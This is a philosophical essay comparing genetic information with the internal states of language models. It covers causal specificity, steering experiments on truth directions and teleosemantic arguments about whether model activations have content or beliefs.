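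The measure of causal specificity is the mutual information between interventions on a cause C and the resulting effect E:

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

Here H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, before anyone knows how C has been set, and H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains once they know. The hat means that someone sets C instead of observing it, which makes the measure asymmetric. For example, warming a turtle's nest can change the sex of the hatchlings, but changing a hatchling's sex would not warm the nest. Setting C also excludes correlations that come from a common cause. A barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the specificity is zero.

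Griffiths and colleagues emphasise that the measure has no definite value until someone assigns a probability to each setting of C. It measures how much control C offers if all settings are equally probable, and how far C explains the differences found in a population if the probabilities are the actual frequencies there.

They applied the measure to DNA and other factors in the making of mRNA, and DNA did not always score higher. Their most striking case is Dscam, a fruit-fly gene whose RNA can be spliced in 38,016 ways. All the neurons in one fly have the same version of the gene, so DNA has a specificity of 0 bits for the differences between their mRNAs, whereas splicing has log₂ 38,016, or about 15.2 bits. The two closely related human genes have three splice variants each, which gives 1.6 bits for splicing and 1 bit for DNA. For a class of about 100 vertebrate genes with some 150 variants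 each, splicing has 7.2 bits and DNA 6.6.

Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, accepts the measure but objects to the range of interventions behind these figures. DNA scores zero in the fly only because the calculation leaves out every version of the gene that the fly doesn't have. Counting every physically possible intervention would be no better, since one could imagine splicing enzymes that change their target after every cut. Weber proposes counting only "biologically normal" interventions, which are changes that natural processes could produce with a non-negligible probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally.

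By this standard, splicing in Dscam stays at 15.2 bits. Enzymes with different targets would find no matching signals in the same RNA, so they would not splice it at all. The figure for DNA rises enormously. A typical gene of 999 bases specifies 333 amino acids, and 20³³³ possible proteins make about 1,440 bits. Hardly any of those proteins could arise in practice, so Weber also allows just two changed amino acids:

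log₂ [ (333 × 332 / 2) × 20² ] ≈ 24.4 bits

This figure is slightly too high, because changing one base can produce only some of the twenty amino acids. Correcting for that removes a few bits and still leaves DNA ahead. But the two calculations answer different questions, so neither figure is the gene's true specificity. Splicing explains why the neurons of one fly differ from each other, while DNA offers more ways to change the protein.

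### "True" or just "yes"?

The measure applies unchanged to language models. In steering, a researcher picks a direction d and replaces an activation h with h + αd, where α sets the size and sign of the change. The value of α is the cause, and the model's answer is the effect.

Suppose that she adds a supposed truth direction in half the trials and subtracts it in the other half, and asks "Is the statement true?" The model answers "yes" 90% of the time in the first half and 10% in the second. Overall, "yes" and "no" are equally common, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the setting is known, the remaining uncertainty is

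−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and the specificity is about 0.53 bits. As with genes, the figure depends on the chosen probabilities. If she added the direction in 90% of trials instead of half, the same model with the same responses would give only 0.21 bits.

A direction that makes the model say "yes" regardless of truth could produce the same result. Asking "Is the statement false?" distinguishes such a direction from one that represents truth.

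| Direction | Question | "Yes" when added | "Yes" when subtracted | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is the statement true? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Truth | Is the statement false? | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Saying "yes" | Is the statement true? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Saying "yes" | Is the statement false? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

Every row has the same number of bits because the measure doesn't depend on which answer goes with which setting. The two directions differ only when the researcher pools the two questions, and the result then depends on what she counts as the effect. If she counts the word, the truth direction has a specificity of zero, since "yes" is equally common under both settings, while the "yes" direction still has 0.53 bits. If she counts the verdict on the statement, the truth direction has 0.53 bits and the "yes" direction has zero.

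Reversing the question eliminates only this one rival. A direction for common belief could still pass.

### Experiments on truth directions

Marks and Tegmark ran an early test of this kind on LLaMA-2 models, which are now long out of date. To find out where to intervene, they gave a model two prompts. One ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false, and the other replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto". They then copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run. Activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, affected whether the model favoured "TRUE" or "FALSE".

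Next they shifted these activations along directions taken from various probes. The test statements were about the meanings of Spanish words, and each prompt ended with "This statement is:". They measured the result with a normalized indirect effect. For false statements pushed towards "true", it is

NIE = (D_pushed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Zero means that the push did nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. If D were normally −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the push raised the former to 0.45, the effect would be 0.85.

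They found this effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, using a direction that runs from the average false statement about cities to the average true one, with both plain and negated sentences. When the intervention went from true to false instead, the effect was 0.97. With the same training data, a direction from logistic regression, the standard way of fitting a linear probe, had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which direction the model uses.

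One result complicates the claim that the model was responding to truth. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely and stated no facts. It was a poor truth probe, doing worse than chance on some datasets, but it worked well for steering, with effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. This may be because likelihood and truth were almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish statements, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. They also always asked for the verdict in the same form, so steering might only have made the model prefer the word "TRUE". That seems unlikely because their directions came from statements with no question attached, but reversing the question would have tested it directly.

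If a state is anything like a belief, changing it should also change how the model evaluates related statements. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. A typical prompt contained a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", and a proposed answer. They trained probes on answers without premises and then added the premises. In one 7-billion-parameter model, a probe gave answers an average probability of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 when the premises supported them and 0.24 when the premises contradicted them.

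The probe's response to the premise may not show sensitivity to evidence, because replacing the premise with random characters moved the same probe's output about as far, on average, as the real premise had. Training the probe with premises present roughly halved this effect of irrelevant text.

Schouten and colleagues then steered the activations of the premises without changing the text. When they pushed an asserted premise towards "false" in the 13-billion-parameter model, the probability of answers that the premise supported fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers that it contradicted rose. Both would have fallen if the push had simply carried over from the premise to the answer, so the effect depended on how the two sentences were related. This resembles the effect of a belief more than a change in a single word does. But Schouten and colleagues measured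 the answer's probability along the same direction that they had used to move the premise. They therefore showed that one internal state affects another, but did not show that the model would say something different.

### Steering a model's reading of a story

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) followed such states through longer texts. They had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model read short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate the story from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, fear and other emotions. They call these ratings the model's beliefs, and calculated each one by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each score. Happiness ratings fell when the hero tumbled into a hole, then rose again when he rescued the creatures trapped there. Linear probes could predict the ratings from activations recorded while the model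 read the story without being asked about emotions, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Steering changed the course of the ratings, but not with every method. Pushing activations along a probe's direction at one layer had no lasting effect, because later layers undid the change. Pushing at seven layers at once worked, as did a single push along the difference between two average activations. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a state.

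Steering along a direction also changed more than the emotion it was named for. For example, steering towards sadness raised ratings of anger and lowered ratings of happiness. The closer two emotions lay in a map that Bigelow and colleagues built from the model's ratings, the more steering one tended to affect the other (correlation 0.65). This spillover isn't necessarily a defect, since a person who comes to find a story sadder may well find it less happy too. But it means that a researcher who tries to change one "belief" will usually change several, and has to measure the others to know what she has changed.

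### Activations that no text would produce

Weber's worry about bizarre splicing enzymes also applies to steering. A researcher can set an activation to any values, including ones that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and notes that some experiments multiply the strength of a feature by as much as 15. Even copying part of an activation from a real run can create a combination that never occurs naturally. An unnatural activation is sometimes harmless, because the later layers respond as they would to a natural one. In other cases, it triggers a response that plays no part in the model's normal operation.

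One precaution is to compare the chosen direction with random ones. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies a direction that affects which language a model writes in, applies random pushes of exactly the same size. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one under study. If random pushes leave the language alone, general disruption cannot explain the effect. The paper also tries removing the direction altogether:

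h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d

where μ is the average activation and d has length 1. This sets every activation to the average along d and leaves everything else as it was. Adding a direction tests whether it can produce an effect, and removing it tests whether the model needs it.

However, random pushes cannot show whether the deliberate push stayed within the natural range, which has to be measured separately. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared altered activations in the model Gemma 3 with unaltered ones. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the natural variation between trials of 0.90 to 1.11, and their directions had barely changed. Most persuasively, interventions at other token positions disturbed the activations about as much but did not have the same effect.

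Weber's two conditions translate fairly well into a standard for such experiments. Some ordinary text should be able to produce the altered activation, or one very like it, and the rest of the model should go on working normally. We can learn how the model normally works from interventions that meet this standard. Stronger interventions may still be useful to someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour.

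### The next word, the answer and conduct

Even a well-conducted intervention may show only that the model's output changed. Marks and Tegmark measured the probabilities of two possible next words. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) argues that a changed answer is not enough to show that steering changed what the model took to be true, because steering might act directly on the choice of answer and bypass the computation that normally leads to it. The paper therefore compares the steering vector with the activation the model itself has when the target value is the real one. If the two differ, the researcher may have controlled the behaviour without giving the model a new value to compute from.

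Control over a model's actions is even harder to establish. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied models that choose actions over a series of steps. A nonlinear probe on activations from late in the model's reasoning predicted how settled the choice of action was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a prediction from length alone. But steering along a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. The paper notes that no steering direction is known to work on this model, so the method may be at fault. The probe also predicted how settled a choice was, not which action the model would choose. Even with these caveats, it would have been wrong to infer control from the probe's success.

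How far a state's effects extend also depends on the layers that respond to it, and further training can change those layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) steers with truth directions and with directions for who wrote a text, and transplants activations between versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning. It concludes that training after pretraining changes how models read out what they represent. The same state can therefore lead to different answers in two versions of one model, much as a triplet of bases would specify a different amino acid if the cell had different carrier molecules.

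On the restricted thesis, genes code only for effects that follow from them by a fixed rule, not for effects that depend on many interacting causes. Beliefs have no comparable fixed rule. The belief that it is raining may lead one person to take an umbrella and another to stay at home, and it leads the same person to answer "yes" to some questions and "no" to others. Evidence for a belief therefore has to come from varied effects that make sense together. High specificity for a single word is compatible with a belief, but a mechanism that only selects that word would be at least as specific.

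### Control cannot be mistaken

An intervention passes every test so far if it stays within the natural range, has an effect that reverses when the question is reversed, and changes the model's behavior as well as its words. Passing shows that the model uses the state, which is the second of Harding's three conditions for representation. It doesn't settle whether the state can misrepresent anything, because causal specificity, like correlation, doesn't determine what would count as an error.

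Crick information is an example of this. If a mutation changes one base in a gene, the cell may build a protein that doesn't work, but the altered gene determines that protein's sequence as precisely as the original gene determined the original sequence. Similarly, Griffiths observes that human genes carry the causal information that a child exposed to thalidomide will grow only rudimentary limbs, although nobody calls this an instruction.

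Suppose that a researcher steers a model so that it calls "The city of Chicago is in Canada" true. The measure records only that she set a variable and got the answer that goes with that setting, which isn't enough to show that she gave the model a false belief. A dimmer can be too low for reading, but only by the standards of someone who wants to read. Similarly, the researcher can call the steered state false because she knows where Chicago is, and her knowledge is not part of that state.

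Control without the possibility of error therefore supports only a thin reading of "the model believes that Chicago is in Canada". It supports that reading better than correlation does, because it shows that later computation would have gone differently without the state. The literal reading also requires something that the state ought to match, whether or not it does. The most developed proposal is to look for that standard in the state's selected function, which is the effect for which a process such as natural selection or training kept the state.

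## Selected function: where semantic content could come from

Natural selection kept hearts because they pump blood. Hearts also thump, but the sound didn't help our ancestors survive or reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function and the sound is a side effect. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why a doctor can say it is failing. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that derive semantic content from functions of this kind. Its central idea is that a representation can be wrong in roughly the way a heart can fail.

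### How a function makes room for error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains the difficulty with the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. If a mental state represented whatever caused it, hers would represent a cat or a small fox, and her belief would be true. Any other animal she mistook for a cat would widen the content in the same way, so she could never be wrong.

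Appealing to a state's function keeps its content from widening to include foxes. If evolution or learning gave Joan this state because it tended to occur when a cat was there, then its function is to occur when a cat is there. When the fox triggers the state, it fails to perform that function, so Joan's belief is false.

Theorists disagree about which histories can give something a function. Karen Neander's definition, written for physiology, covers inherited parts. On her definition, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped ancestors reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Fred Dretske also counted learning, in which conditioning recruits a state for a job. Justin Garson argues that selection doesn't require copying, as long as some structures persist and others disappear because of what they do. A language model has no ancestors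 in Neander's sense, so any functions its activations have must come from learning or from the kind of selection Garson describes.

This gives the thalidomide cases the standard they lacked. Natural selection kept certain genes because they helped build working limbs, so building working limbs is their function. In the affected children, those genes failed to perform it.

### Why legs do not represent walking

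Having a function is not enough to give something semantic content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on biological information points out, legs are for walking but do not represent walking, and enzymes are for speeding up reactions but do not instruct anything to react. A lame leg fails at its function, but we wouldn't call it false. If genes carry messages and legs don't, something other than function must explain the difference.

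Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison suggested in 1996 that the difference is developmental. Natural selection kept genes because they help build the organism, and legs because of what they do once they are built. Sterelny and his colleagues accepted that anything else with a selected role in development has semantic content too. But their proposal excludes some good candidates. During pregnancy, levels of the hormone prolactin rise and the mammary glands respond by preparing to make milk. Prolactin looks like a clear example of a signal, but its function isn't specifically developmental, so on their account it carries no message. The proposal is also hard to apply to a language model. A model's weights stay fixed while it processes text, and the closest thing to a developmental role is influencing later layers, which almost every activation does.

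John Maynard Smith argued in 2000 that only genes carry semantic information about the organism, because only their relation to its traits is arbitrary. He compared this to language, where nothing about the sound of "dog" suits it to dogs. Peter Godfrey-Smith, who wrote the encyclopedia entry with Sterelny, doubts that this arbitrariness sets genes apart. Each step from DNA to protein follows ordinary chemistry. The pairing of DNA triplets with amino acids seems arbitrary because people compare the two ends of the chain and skip the carrier molecules and enzymes in between. Any other process in the cell would seem just as arbitrary if we skipped three or four of its steps.

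Ulrich Stegmann showed in 2004 that the genetic code is arbitrary in some senses of the word but not others. Cells could use a different code if their carrier molecules changed to match. But most other codes would work less well, because the actual one is close to the best possible at limiting the damage from errors. Many single-base mutations leave the amino acid the same or replace it with a chemically similar one.

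Truth directions are arbitrary in the sense that a different one would do if the rest of the model changed to match. Suppose that later parts of a model multiply an activation h by weights W. If R is a rotation and R⁻¹ reverses it, then

(W R⁻¹)(R h) = W h

so we could rotate every activation at that layer, adjust everything that reads it, and get exactly the same outputs from a truth direction that points somewhere else. But the same is true of every direction in the layer, including one that records only whether the last token was a comma. Arbitrariness therefore cannot tell us which directions have content about the world.

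### Finding the reader

Nicholas Shea's answer draws on Ruth Millikan, for whom a representation stands between a producer and a consumer, or reader. A representation describes a condition if the reader's response serves the reader's functions only when that condition holds. It gives an instruction if its function is to get the reader to bring a condition about. A high level of prolactin could do both. It describes the animal as pregnant, because preparing to make milk is useful only during pregnancy, and it instructs the glands to prepare. Legs have no content on this account because no other part of the body uses them as a guide to how things are.

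Shea thinks that genes both describe and instruct. In dry regions of Australia, natural selection has favored genes that give trees leaves whose shape and surface limit water loss. These genes instruct the growing tree to make such leaves, and they also describe the conditions it will face as dry. If a seed from one of these trees sprouts beside a reliable stream, the description is false.

It is less clear what sends and reads these messages. For Shea, the sender is natural selection, acting on the population's genes, and the reader is the organism's whole developmental system. Godfrey-Smith and Sterelny object that neither is a mechanism that biologists would identify independently of the theory. By contrast, biologists can study the ribosome and its carrier molecules without first deciding whether genes carry information. Nothing comparable reads a message about a whole limb, and no part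 of the embryo even checks that the left limbs match the right ones.

The two authors conclude from this that talk of messages is more plausibly an analogy the less clearly the sender and reader correspond to independently recognised mechanisms. By this test, the literal reading is much stronger for a claim about a protein's sequence than for a claim about the length of an arm. The test puts the boundary between literal and analogical claims about where Godfrey-Smith's restricted coding thesis does.

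Applying the test to a language model requires identifying which component reads the truth direction and what it does with it. Steering experiments show that something after the chosen layer responds to the direction, but calling the reader "the later layers" is hardly more specific than calling it "the developmental system". A stronger case would identify components that take the direction as input and show that their contribution improves the model's output only when the statement is true. Components that only select the word "TRUE" would also be readers, but of a much more limited message.

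### The argument from training

Teleosemantics gives the following argument that some activations literally have content:

1. Training selects some of a model's internal states over others.
2. It keeps some of these states because they track a condition in the world.
3. Later components of the model read them.
4. These states therefore represent that condition, and are wrong when they occur without it.

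Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend an argument of this form in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They claim only that activations can be about the world independently of human interpreters, and they explicitly leave open whether models understand anything or have mental states.

The premise that training selects faces an obvious objection, since nothing in training competes or reproduces. A program measures the model's error L and changes each weight w by a small step:

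w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w gives the rate at which the error would rise if w increased, and η sets the size of the step. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), accept that training differs from natural selection, because mutations are random and these steps are not. They don't think the difference matters, since both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. This seems right, because a structure's function depends on why it is still there, and in both cases it is still there partly because of what it did.

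Training keeps weights, whereas probes read activations, which exist only while the model processes a text. On Millikan's account, though, a new item can get its function from the mechanism that produces it. So if training kept certain weights because they produced a certain activation in response to true statements, that activation has the function of occurring with true statements, even ones that nobody has written before. But a probe can detect patterns that have no function just as well as those that do. Some patterns without a function are left over from the random starting weights, and others are side effects of useful patterns, as the sound of a heartbeat is a side effect of pumping blood.

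The premise that some states persist because they track the world is easiest to defend for fine-tuning. Developers often reward factually accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the facts as well as on patterns in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if an internal state survives fine-tuning because it helps the model give accurate answers, its function is to carry information about the relevant facts. A state can have this function even if the model is unreliable. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, but those reactions still represent a predator, incorrectly, as present.

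They make a more tentative argument about pretraining. The same fact can be stated in many ways, so a model can save space by storing the fact instead of each sentence that states it. For example, if the training text states the country of each of 500 cities in 40 different ways, a model could memorise 20,000 sentences or store 500 facts and 40 sentence patterns. Training favours the second method because the model has a limited number of weights and has to predict sentences it hasn't seen.

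The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When Li's team left out of training all games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the total, the model did equally well on them. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the activations for "mine", "yours" and "empty". Flipping a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the activations changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board.

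This also supports the remaining premise, because something in the later layers takes the board state as input and produces legal moves. Some researchers think it consists of thousands of narrow rules linking board positions to moves, not a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that this may make the system's behaviour less mind-like. But it doesn't rule out content, because even a mechanism as crude as a ribosome counts as a reader.

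Othello is an unusually favourable case because its pieces and squares are fixed and its rules determine exactly which moves are legal. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to produce content about the world only in limited domains. A direction that is supposed to track the truth of any statement would have to cover a far wider domain than a board game.

### Can a text-only model refer to anything?

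Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave this objection its best-known form in 2020. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the things they mention, such as coconuts, but it learns which signals usually follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies to one person in the other's place. Bender and Koller conclude that neither the octopus nor a model trained only on text knows what the messages mean.

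Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that indirect contact is enough. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned about it from others who had learned about it from physicists. A model trained on human writing extends this chain. This answers the claim that the model has no connection with coconuts, but a connection supplies only correlation, and the history of selection still has to provide the function.

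Other philosophers appeal to structure. A map represents a city partly because distances on the page correspond to distances on the ground, and researchers have found similar correspondences inside models. In three text-only models, for example, colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" tended to have more similar activations when the colours themselves were more similar. In other models, activations for historical events lay along a line in order of date.

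Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that almost any structure corresponds to almost any other, given enough freedom in how to match their parts. A correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it and the system's success at some task depends on how good the match is. Rats meet this standard on some models of how they navigate. Certain cells in a rat's brain are each active mainly when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. The brain can use these connections to find the shortest route to a goal, and a worse match between the connections and the layout of the places would produce worse routes.

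Williams also notes that a real correspondence can mislead. A model's activations may match the colours only because they match something else that does, such as patterns in how people use colour words, and that other match may explain the model's success. He still takes seriously the possibility that text-only models represent the world. To show that they do, researchers would have to find a task at which the model succeeds because its activations match the colours themselves.

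Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. Internal states should carry information, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet all five and conclude that models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether models have beliefs. They also report counterevidence. Some models that have learned that A is B cannot say that B is A, and GPT-4o failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle. They admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly satisfy some of the conditions. Meeting the conditions is therefore a matter of degree, and a model could represent a game board well but the truth of arbitrary sentences badly.

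### Does a next-word predictor believe anything?

In 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know or believe anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. According to Shanahan, when we ask it who was the first person to walk on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of the text it learned from. On this view, the answer "Neil Armstrong" is correct as a prediction about text, but the model has no belief about who walked on the Moon.

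Levinstein and Herrmann think this rests on a philosophical mistake. A training goal does not determine how a model achieves it, and tracking the truth could help a model predict text, just as it helped our ancestors reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein give the more specific example that representing some physics helps a model predict the next word in a physics textbook.

An early version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* put this in terms of two kinds of function. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and its ultimate functions are whatever it achieves by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Similarly, a heart contracts to pump blood, and pumps blood to deliver oxygen. Shanahan's description of the proximate function is correct, but it doesn't show that this is the model's only function.

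The reply defeats an argument that language models lack beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have any. A model can predict text by tracking the truth, but it can also use memorised phrases and superficial regularities. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore treat whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

### What did training select for?

Even if the argument from training succeeds and a supposed truth direction has content, that content could be about something other than truth. Training might have kept the direction because it tracked what is true, what wording is likely, what people commonly assert, or what raters approve of. The same activation would represent something different in each case.

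Suppose the direction marks three sentences as "true". The first, "Bats are blind", is a popular misconception that the raters share. The second, "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", is also a popular misconception, but the raters know it is false. The third, "It is within France that the city named Paris has its location", is true and uncontroversial, but few people would put it that way.

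| If the direction's function is to track | "Bats are blind" | "The Great Wall…" | "It is within France…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Likely wording | Right | Right | Wrong |
| What people commonly assert | Right | Right | Right |
| What raters approve of | Right | Wrong | Right |

Every row has the same activations but a different standard for correctness, so researchers cannot say whether the model has made a mistake about bats until they know the direction's function.

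A common example of this problem is the toad. Toads have a perceptual state that occurs in response to small, dark, moving objects and that helped their ancestors catch flies. Neander holds that the state represents small, dark, moving objects, because those are what it responds to. On Millikan's approach it represents food, because the toad benefits from snapping only if the object is food. When a toad snaps at an inedible pellet rolled past it, its perception is accurate on Neander's account and mistaken on Millikan's. Neander and Millikan disagree about which part of the toad's evolutionary history determines what the state represents.

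Two recent papers deny that training gives models content about the world in the way that Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) concludes that after pretraining, activations represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in ratings of answers. It adds that a model may not need to represent the world to understand it. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu 2026) argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from organisms that natural selection shaped to feed and flee, whereas training selects models for adequate language. Any link between the models' history and the world therefore comes indirectly, through the human raters.

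Both papers are right that training never compares an answer directly with the world. Pretraining rewards matching what somebody wrote, which reflects what people believe or want others to believe, and fine-tuning often rewards what a rater prefers. Because Millikan's approach ties a representation's content to the condition that its reader's success depends on, this favours the view that the model represents opinion rather than fact.

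Selection can still favour truth, depending on what kind of mistakes the raters make. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, one true and one false in each, and prefer the false one in 60. An internal state that tracked the truth would be rewarded 940 times, and one that tracked the raters' opinions would be rewarded all 1,000 times. But if the 60 mistakes were lapses of attention, nothing in the answers would predict them. No state could then track the raters' opinions better than one that tracked the truth, so training would keep a state that tracked the truth. If the raters shared a misconception, a state that reproduced it would be rewarded more often, and training would favour that state instead.

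The same reasoning applies to pretraining. When writers' mistakes are scattered, the fact itself is often the best single predictor of what they will write, and other states can adjust the prediction for a novelist or a conspiracy theorist, but common opinion is a better predictor when nearly everyone makes the same mistake. So a direction's function may differ by subject. It could be to track the truth about capital cities and common opinion about nutrition. The ICML paper's claim about word statistics seems too strong as a general rule, because the simplest description of the intervention in Othello-GPT is that it flipped a piece on a board. The paper's claim about human beliefs is more plausible, especially for subjects where people make the same mistakes.

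Some newer training doesn't depend on opinion in this way. For example, developers can reward a model when its code passes a set of tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière, returning to their argument in 2026, point to robots whose models learn from images, language and movements together. Training keeps some of these models' states because they help the robot choose actions that have the intended result. A person may still have decided what counts as success, but whether a gripper has picked up a cup doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

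Later training can also change a function. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings that were for flying, but they no longer have that function. Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith have each proposed that recent selection determines what a part is for now. On that view, a state that pretraining kept because it predicted text could acquire the function of winning approval, as long as fine-tuning exerted pressure on it. If fine-tuning left the state alone, its older function would presumably remain. What a direction represents could therefore change from one version of a model to the next, even if a probe performed equally well on both.

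Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's contents don't match human concepts at all. A model's training and conditions for success are unlike ours, so it may track features of the world that we have no words for. A direction could then coincide with truth on every sentence researchers have tried and still represent neither truth nor any of the alternatives in the table.

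### Two models with identical weights

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a normally trained model and another whose random starting weights happen to match the trained weights exactly. For a model with eight billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 128 billion, so nobody will ever encounter such a pair. The case still isolates the history requirement, because the two models produce the same activations and answers, and every probe and steering experiment gives the same result on both.

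Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that only the trained model represents anything. When the accidental model comes into existence, nothing in the world has influenced its weights and no process has selected them, so its states have no functions and cannot misrepresent. This is the standard teleosemantic answer to an older puzzle, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a man who is atom for atom like a living person. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because its weights result from the original's training.

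Many people find this hard to believe. If both models called Chicago a Canadian city, the trained one would have made an error and the other would have produced a meaningless string. Yet anyone who relied on them would be equally misled, and a developer who wanted to predict what the second would do next could use everything that she had learned about the first. Content that depends on history adds nothing to such predictions. (Arnon Levy has a related objection to genetic messages, that a function explains why something exists and not how it works.)

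If the requirement is correct, examining a model's weights and activations cannot by itself show that a state has content, because examining the accidental model would give the same results. Researchers would also need evidence about training, such as when the state appeared, which examples strengthened it and whether the error rose when they removed it during training. Developers can often collect this evidence by saving a model at many points in training and rerunning the process with different data, whereas biologists can rarely do anything similar for a gene.

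The main alternative, proposed by the philosopher Robert Cummins, defines a part's function as what it contributes to the system now. The two models would then have the same functions and, on a theory that bases content on function, the same contents. But this definition has trouble with parts that fail, because a part that cannot do something doesn't contribute it. Some supporters of the definition say that a part malfunctions when it does something statistically unusual. That gives the wrong result for a language model. If a direction reliably marked negated sentences the wrong way round, its behaviour would be usual, so by this standard it would never be in error.

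## Belief talk as a thin truth or a useful fiction

The most developed attempt to give genes and activations literal content relies on selected function, but some philosophers think biology doesn't need such content. Sahotra Sarkar uses "information" in a sense that doesn't involve meaning, which makes the claim that genes encode information for proteins true in a thin sense. Arnon Levy keeps the word's ordinary meaning and concludes that the claim is a fiction that helps biologists reason. Both views have counterparts in discussions of language models' beliefs.

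### Information without meaning

Sarkar's 2003 account starts with two sets, A and B, and a relation that pairs members of A with members of B. If A contains DNA triplets and B contains amino acids, the relation pairs both TTT and TTC with phenylalanine, so Sarkar treats these two triplets as equivalent. A carries "specific information" for B if non-equivalent triplets always pair with different amino acids. A also "encodes" B if the pairing is arbitrary, which means roughly that evolution could have produced other pairings and that we could learn as much from a copy of the sequence on paper as from the molecule.

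This definition does not refer to truth or error. Sarkar thinks that the demand for meaning comes from the philosophy of language and mind, and that it raises only spurious problems for biology.

Stegmann (2009) argues in *DNA, Inference, and Information* that information in Sarkar's sense is whatever we can learn about one thing from another, as when we work out where the planets will be from where they are now. On this account, it lacks four features of the ordinary notion of genetic information, including the possibility of error. A cook who follows a recipe wrongly has made a mistake even if most cooks do the same, but Sarkar's relation doesn't allow for a wrong result.

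Stegmann also argues that Sarkar's conditions for encoding don't single out genes. In Costa Rican forests, wrens live on the ground, hummingbirds in the understorey and toucans in the canopy, and evolution could have arranged them differently. Under Sarkar's conditions, the layers of the forest therefore encode their birds. The account also doesn't capture the direction from DNA to protein, because we can infer possible triplets from an amino acid as well as the reverse. Finally, genetic information is supposed to help cause the protein, but our ability to infer one sequence from another plays no part in the cell.

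The problem about causes is the most serious one for probes. Villuri and colleagues' definition of "knows" is very close to Sarkar's account, since it requires only that a linear observer could predict the right verdict from the activations. Suppose a model answers a question correctly and a researcher explains this by saying that it knew the answer. If "knew" means only that an observer could have predicted the answer, she has explained nothing, because no observer took part in the computation. Whatever makes the prediction possible may well have produced the answer too, but that is a further causal claim, and she needs an intervention to support it.

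Stegmann grants that losing these features would not matter if no theory could preserve them. A thin definition can also be good enough for a limited purpose. In bacteria, DNA sequences predict amino acid sequences well, whatever we call the relation. Similarly, a probe that predicts errors is enough for someone who wants to flag answers that are probably wrong, even if "knows" means nothing more than that.

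### A metaphor with right and wrong uses

Biology textbooks say that insulin informs muscle cells that blood glucose is high and directs them to break more of it down. In *Information in Biology*, Levy denies that a hormone literally informs or directs anything. He thinks such descriptions are metaphors that biologists use seriously, usually without noticing that they are metaphors.

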